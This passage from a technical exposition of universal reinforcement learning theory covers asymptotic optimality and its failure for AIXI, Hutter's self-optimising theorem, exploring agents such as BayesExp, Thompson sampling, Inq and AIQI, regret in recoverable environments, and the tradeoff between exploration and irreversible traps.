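along the histories $h_k$ that $\pi$ itself produces. Strong asymptotic optimality requires this with probability one. Weak asymptotic optimality requires only that the average gap over the cycles so far tends to zero with probability one, so the policy may keep making bad mistakes if they become rare enough.

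Hutter conjectured that AIXI was weakly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments. Orseau (2010) refuted this in *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors*. The result covers any fixed prior, so no choice of universal machine makes AIXI weakly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments.

*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, Leike's thesis, gives a short proof. In an environment $\mu$, the agent can exploit, which gives a reward of 1/2 and changes nothing, or explore, which starts a wait without reward before the agent can choose again. If it explores in cycle $t$, the wait lasts until only $1/t$ of the discount weight remaining at cycle $t$ is left. With a discount factor of 0.99, the wait is 459 cycles for $t = 100$ and 688 cycles for $t = 1{,}000$.

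Suppose AIXI explored infinitely often in $\mu$. Whenever it explored in cycle $t$, its true value would be at most $1/t$, so its estimate of that value would also tend to zero in those cycles. But $\mu$ is deterministic, so its weight never falls below the initial $w_\mu$, as in the earlier proof that AIXI is not computable. Exploiting forever has value 1/2 in $\mu$, so AIXI can always expect at least $w_\mu/2$. This contradicts the estimate tending to zero, so AIXI must eventually stop exploring.

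Another environment copies $\mu$ until AIXI has explored for the last time, and from then on gives reward 1 whenever the agent explores. AIXI gets the same percepts as in $\mu$, so it keeps exploiting and gets 1/2 per cycle when it could get 1 by exploring. The gap stays at 1/2 forever, so the average gap can't tend to zero either. Orseau calls this the "good enough" effect.

The universal machine influences when AIXI stops exploring, and therefore which environments it fails in. If $w_\mu=2^{-20}$, the argument can exclude exploration only once $1/t$ falls below $2^{-21}$, after about two million cycles, so the theorem doesn't show that AIXI stops early. AIXI may still stop much sooner, because the weight of $\mu$ rises as the history rules out competing environments.

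A longer horizon doesn't prevent the failure, because the environment can lengthen the wait to match. The environment's program must therefore compute the agent's effective horizon, which is why Orseau (2013), in *Asymptotic non-learnability of universal agents with computable horizon functions*, restricts the horizon functions to computable ones. The proof above doesn't cover Hutter's universal discount, because its effective horizon grows faster than every computable function.

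### Classes in which a Bayesian agent learns to act optimally

In smaller classes of environments, a Bayesian agent can have a guarantee that holds for every prior. Suppose a policy $\pi$ produces the history in the true environment $\mu$, and suppose there are policies $\pi_1,\pi_2,\ldots$ such that switching to $\pi_k$ in cycle $k$ becomes almost optimal in every environment $\nu$ of the class:

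$$V_\nu^*(h_k)-V_\nu^{\pi_k}(h_k)\;\to\;0 .$$

Hutter's self-optimising theorem states that switching to the Bayes-optimal policy $\pi_\xi$ then also becomes almost optimal in $\mu$. The proof compares weighted gaps. With $w_\nu(h_k)$ for the posterior weights,

$$w_\mu(h_k)\big(V_\mu^*-V_\mu^{\pi_\xi}\big)\;\le\;\sum_\nu w_\nu(h_k)\big(V_\nu^*-V_\nu^{\pi_\xi}\big)\;\le\;\sum_\nu w_\nu(h_k)\big(V_\nu^*-V_\nu^{\pi_k}\big),$$

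where all values are those after $h_k$. The first step adds the gaps in the other environments, none of which is negative. The second holds because no policy has a higher average value than $\pi_\xi$. The last sum tends to zero, while the weight of the true environment stays away from zero with probability one. The gap on the left must therefore tend to zero. The proof uses nothing about the prior except that $w_\mu$ is positive.

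Leike notes that the theorem has caused great confusion because its original statement did not make clear which policy produces the history. If $\pi$ is the Bayesian agent itself, and the condition holds for every $\mu$ in the class, the agent is strongly asymptotically optimal. If $\pi$ is some other policy that explores well, the theorem shows only that a Bayesian agent could take over from it successfully. This does not yield a plan to explore for a while and then exploit, because the right time to switch depends on the unknown environment.

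The main application is to ergodic Markov environments with finitely many situations. Hutter proved that a Bayesian agent is strongly asymptotically optimal in this class if its effective horizon grows without limit. The policy $\pi_k$ can ignore the past and explore from scratch, because no earlier mistake is permanent. For a fixed level of confidence, this exploration takes a fixed number of cycles, say 10,000. After a million cycles, an agent with the discount weights $1/(t(t+1))$ gives the next 10,000 only about 1% of its remaining weight. With geometric discounting at 0.99, those 10,000 cycles get almost all the weight, and a dogmatic prior can then keep the agent from ever exploring enough.

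The theorem applies to an agent that considers only ergodic Markov environments. AIXI also gives weight to environments with traps, even when its actual environment is ergodic. The heaven and hell example shows that no policy is self-optimising for all computable environments, so the theorem gives AIXI no guarantee.

### Agents that keep exploring

Some other agents have long-run guarantees for every prior. An asymptotically optimal agent must explore infinitely often for a whole effective horizon at a time. Otherwise it could miss a reward at the end of a long path that becomes available only late in its life.

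The horizon limits what such an agent can achieve. With the discount weights $1/(t(t+1))$, an exploration that starts in cycle 1,000 has to last 99,000 cycles to cover the effective horizon at the 1% level, and by its end it has taken up 99% of the agent's cycles. A deterministic policy can't be weakly asymptotically optimal under such a discount, because each exploration raises its average shortfall from the optimal value again. With a discount factor of 0.99, an exploration takes 459 cycles whenever it starts, which soon becomes a negligible share of the cycles so far. Lattimore and Hutter's *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011) proves that weakly asymptotically optimal agents exist for geometric discounting in all deterministic computable environments, but that none of them is computable.

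BayesExp, from Tor Lattimore's 2013 thesis, adds deliberate exploration to a Bayesian agent. It measures what it could learn by information gain, the expected fall in its uncertainty about which environment is the true one. The designer fixes a sequence of thresholds $\varepsilon_t$ that slowly decreases to zero. In cycle $t$ the agent proceeds as follows:

1. It calculates the largest information gain that any policy could achieve within the effective horizon $H_t(\varepsilon_t)$.
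2. If this exceeds $\varepsilon_t$, it follows the most informative policy for $H_t(\varepsilon_t)$ cycles.
3. Otherwise it takes one action of the Bayes-optimal policy.
4. It updates its weights and starts again.

An agent that looked for surprising percepts instead of information gain could watch coin tosses forever. Information gain avoids this because, once the agent knows that the coin is fair, further tosses don't help it distinguish one environment from another.

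BayesExp escapes from a dogmatic prior. In the earlier example, the agent gives 99% of its weight to an environment that punishes any deviation and 1% to the ordinary mixture. Its uncertainty between the two is about 0.08 bits, which it would remove by breaking the rule once and correctly guessing 1. Once the exploration threshold is below 0.08 bits, the agent has reason to explore, however bad it expects the result to be.

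Lattimore proved that BayesExp is weakly asymptotically optimal if the effective horizon never shrinks and $H_t(\varepsilon_t)/\varepsilon_t$ grows more slowly than $t$. Roughly, this condition keeps the total time spent exploring small. For example, if ten bits of information are missing and each 459-cycle exploration phase supplies at least 0.01 bits, the agent explores for at most about 1,000 phases, or 459,000 cycles, a share of its life that approaches zero as that life gets longer.

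Thompson sampling is a simpler method, which William Thompson proposed in 1933 for problems like the choice between slot machines. Leike's version for general environments has three steps:

1. Draw an environment $\rho$ at random, with probabilities equal to the current posterior weights.
2. Follow the optimal policy for $\rho$ for $H_t(\varepsilon_t)$ cycles.
3. Update the weights and draw again.

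In the two environments described earlier, action 0 gives reward 0.6 until the agent first takes action 1, after which every reward is 1 in $\nu_1$ and 0 in $\nu_2$. With odds of four to one in favor of $\nu_2$, AIXI takes action 0 forever. Thompson sampling has a one in five chance of drawing $\nu_1$ each time it samples an environment, and it takes action 1 when it does. The chance that it hasn't taken action 1 after twenty draws is about 1%.

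Leike proved that Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal in mean, meaning that the expected gap between the optimal value and its own value tends to zero in every environment of the class. The result requires no condition on how fast the horizon grows. To see why it is plausible, suppose the agent draws an environment $\rho$ and follows the policy that is optimal for it. If $\rho$ predicts more reward than the true environment can give, the agent receives less than predicted and learns from it. If $\rho$ predicts too little, following its policy may teach the agent nothing, but following the policy of a better environment drawn later will refute $\rho$. The true environment keeps a positive weight, so good draws never become too rare. For environments with chance events this is only an intuition, and Leike's proof uses a different argument.

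Convergence in mean still allows bad mistakes forever, as long as their probability tends to zero. Leike gives an example with geometric discounting in which Thompson sampling must keep checking whether a path has opened. At each check, the agent's value is at least $(\gamma-\gamma^2)/2$ below the optimal value, or about 0.005 for $\gamma=0.99$, so the agent is not strongly asymptotically optimal.

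No deterministic policy can be strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, and Leike and Hutter's 2015 table lists the property as impossible. However, *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent In General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) presents Inq, an agent with a randomised policy, which has this property in all computable stochastic environments, provided its effective horizon is bounded.

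These guarantees cover every universal prior, but the prior still affects how long the agent takes to meet them. The class of environments contains $\xi$, so a designer can give $\xi$ a prior weight close to one. Thompson sampling then draws $\xi$ nearly every time and acts like AIXI for most of its lifetime.

Exploration can also lose a lot of expected reward under the agent's own prior. Suppose one slot machine always pays 0.995, and exactly one of 1,000 others pays 1 while the rest pay nothing. With a discount factor of 0.99, the Bayes-optimal agent plays the safe machine and forfeits 5 units of reward over 1,000 cycles. Thompson sampling tries about 500 of the other machines on average before it finds the best one, forfeiting at least about 500 units.

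### Regret and recovery

Asymptotic optimality compares the agent with the best policy from its current situation. Regret also counts the reward the agent loses because its earlier actions led to a worse situation. The regret after $m$ cycles is the highest expected total reward that any policy could have obtained minus the agent's expected total, both undiscounted. Learning succeeds in this sense if regret grows more slowly than $m$, so that the average loss per cycle tends to zero.

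This is impossible in general environments. If an agent can't tell which of two actions leads to heaven, it loses $m$ in one of the two environments if it chooses deterministically, and an expected $m/2$ in both if it tosses a fair coin.

Leike therefore assumes that the environment is recoverable:

$$\sup_\pi\Big|\,\mathbf{E}_\mu^{\pi^*}\big[V_\mu^*(h_t)\big]-\mathbf{E}_\mu^{\pi}\big[V_\mu^*(h_t)\big]\Big|\;\to\;0,$$

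where $\pi^*$ is the optimal policy for $\mu$. An agent that has followed any policy $\pi$, even the worst, until cycle $t$ can then switch to the optimal policy and have nearly the same prospects as if it had followed that policy from the start. In a recoverable environment, every policy that is asymptotically optimal in mean has sublinear regret, if the discount weights are positive and never increase and the effective horizon grows more slowly than the agent's age. Thompson sampling therefore has sublinear regret in these environments, whatever the prior.

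Geometric discounting satisfies the conditions on the weights, but its effective horizon stays constant, so the environment would have to allow faster and faster recovery as time passes. If the horizon grows in proportion to age, the agent may repeatedly spend a fixed share of its life exploring. As a compromise, Leike suggests the weights $e^{-\sqrt t}/\sqrt t$, for which the horizon grows more slowly than age. At the 1 per cent level, the effective horizon is about 940 cycles at age 10,000 and 9,200 at age one million.

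### Agents that predict their own returns or actions

All the agents so far plan with models of the environment. The agent AIQI, from *A Model-Free Universal AI* (February 2026), predicts its own future rewards directly. In each cycle it does the following:

1. For every possible action, it predicts the return over the next $H$ cycles with a Bayesian mixture of return predictors.
2. With probability $1-\tau$, it takes the action with the highest predicted return. Otherwise it picks an action at random.
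3. It uses completed returns to update the mixture.

A return is complete only after $H$ cycles, so the agent can't use the most recent returns. AIQI therefore rotates through $N\ge H$ mixtures, each handling the returns from every $N$th cycle.

Yegon Kim and Juho Lee prove that, for any $\varepsilon>0$, suitable parameters make AIQI strongly asymptotically $\varepsilon$-optimal, meaning that with probability one its gap to the optimal value is at most $\varepsilon$ in the limit. For a discount factor of 0.99 and $\varepsilon=0.1$, their conditions require a horizon $H$ of 917 cycles, returns rounded to 1/10,000, at least 1,307 mixtures and at most one random choice per 10,000 cycles on average.

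The theorem doesn't depend on the weights in the mixtures, but it assumes a "grain of truth", meaning that each mixture must include the correct predictor of AIQI's returns. These returns depend on AIQI's policy, which in turn depends on the mixtures. Kim and Lee resolve this circularity with a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs, including programs that can call the oracle.

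AIQI lacks one property that AIXI has on every universal machine. If another policy produced the history, and the class admits a self-optimising policy for that history, AIXI can take over and act almost optimally. AIQI might not, because it has learned which action is best if the old policy continues afterwards. Kim and Lee prove that AIQI can then fall more than $\varepsilon$ below the optimum.

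The same method also repairs the optimality proof for Self-AIXI, an earlier agent that predicts its own actions as well as the environment. If Self-AIXI occasionally takes random actions, it becomes asymptotically $\varepsilon$-optimal without the special assumptions of the original proof.

| Agent | What tends to zero in every environment of the class | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| BayesExp | The average gap so far, with probability one | Effective horizon grows more slowly than age |
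| Thompson sampling | The expected gap | None on the growth of the horizon |
| Inq | The gap itself, with probability one | Bounded effective horizon |
| AIQI | Any excess of the gap over $\varepsilon$, with probability one | Grain of truth; discounting at least as steep as geometric |

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (November 2025) studies agents that treat themselves as part of the world and predict their own actions together with their percepts. The paper uses reflective oracles to construct a class of hypotheses that includes all computable universes and satisfies the grain-of-truth condition. It proves that several such agents converge to an approximate "subjective embedded equilibrium", in which each agent's policy is nearly the best response according to its own beliefs.

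This is a weaker guarantee than asymptotic optimality, because the beliefs may be wrong about actions that nobody takes. An agent can satisfy it while avoiding a harmless action because it wrongly expects harm, and that expectation may come from its prior. When several AIQI agents interact, by contrast, each eventually plays nearly a best response to what the others actually do. Their policies therefore converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium, where no agent could gain much by changing its policy alone. Leike proved a similar result for agents based on Thompson sampling.

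### Exploring the traps

An agent that tries every action will also try irreversible ones. In the earlier example, action 1 ends all reward if $\nu_2$ is the true environment. Thompson sampling takes it as soon as it draws $\nu_1$. BayesExp takes it because the result is worth about 0.72 bits of information. An AIQI agent with the parameters above would choose it at random after 20,000 cycles on average, unless something else led it to do so earlier.

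Leike and Hutter object that BayesExp has to take actions that it knows are very likely to lose it a great deal of reward. Here the agent gives $\nu_2$ a probability of 80%, so it expects a reward of only 0.2 per cycle from action 1, instead of the 0.6 it already gets. Yet the disaster doesn't count against its asymptotic optimality, because once every action brings reward 0, every action is optimal and the gap between the agent's value and the optimal value is zero.

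Like average reward, asymptotic guarantees don't depend on performance over any finite stretch of time, even the early cycles that carry nearly all the discount weight when the agent starts. Leike would prefer bounds on how soon an agent performs well, but considers them impossible in such a general setting without further assumptions.

Not exploring can therefore be sensible for AIXI, since here it keeps the agent out of the trap. But this caution comes from the universal machine, and on the machine with the opposite odds AIXI enters the trap. Leike's thesis credits the philosopher Toby Ord with the concise statement that either the agent gets caught in a trap or it is not asymptotically optimal.
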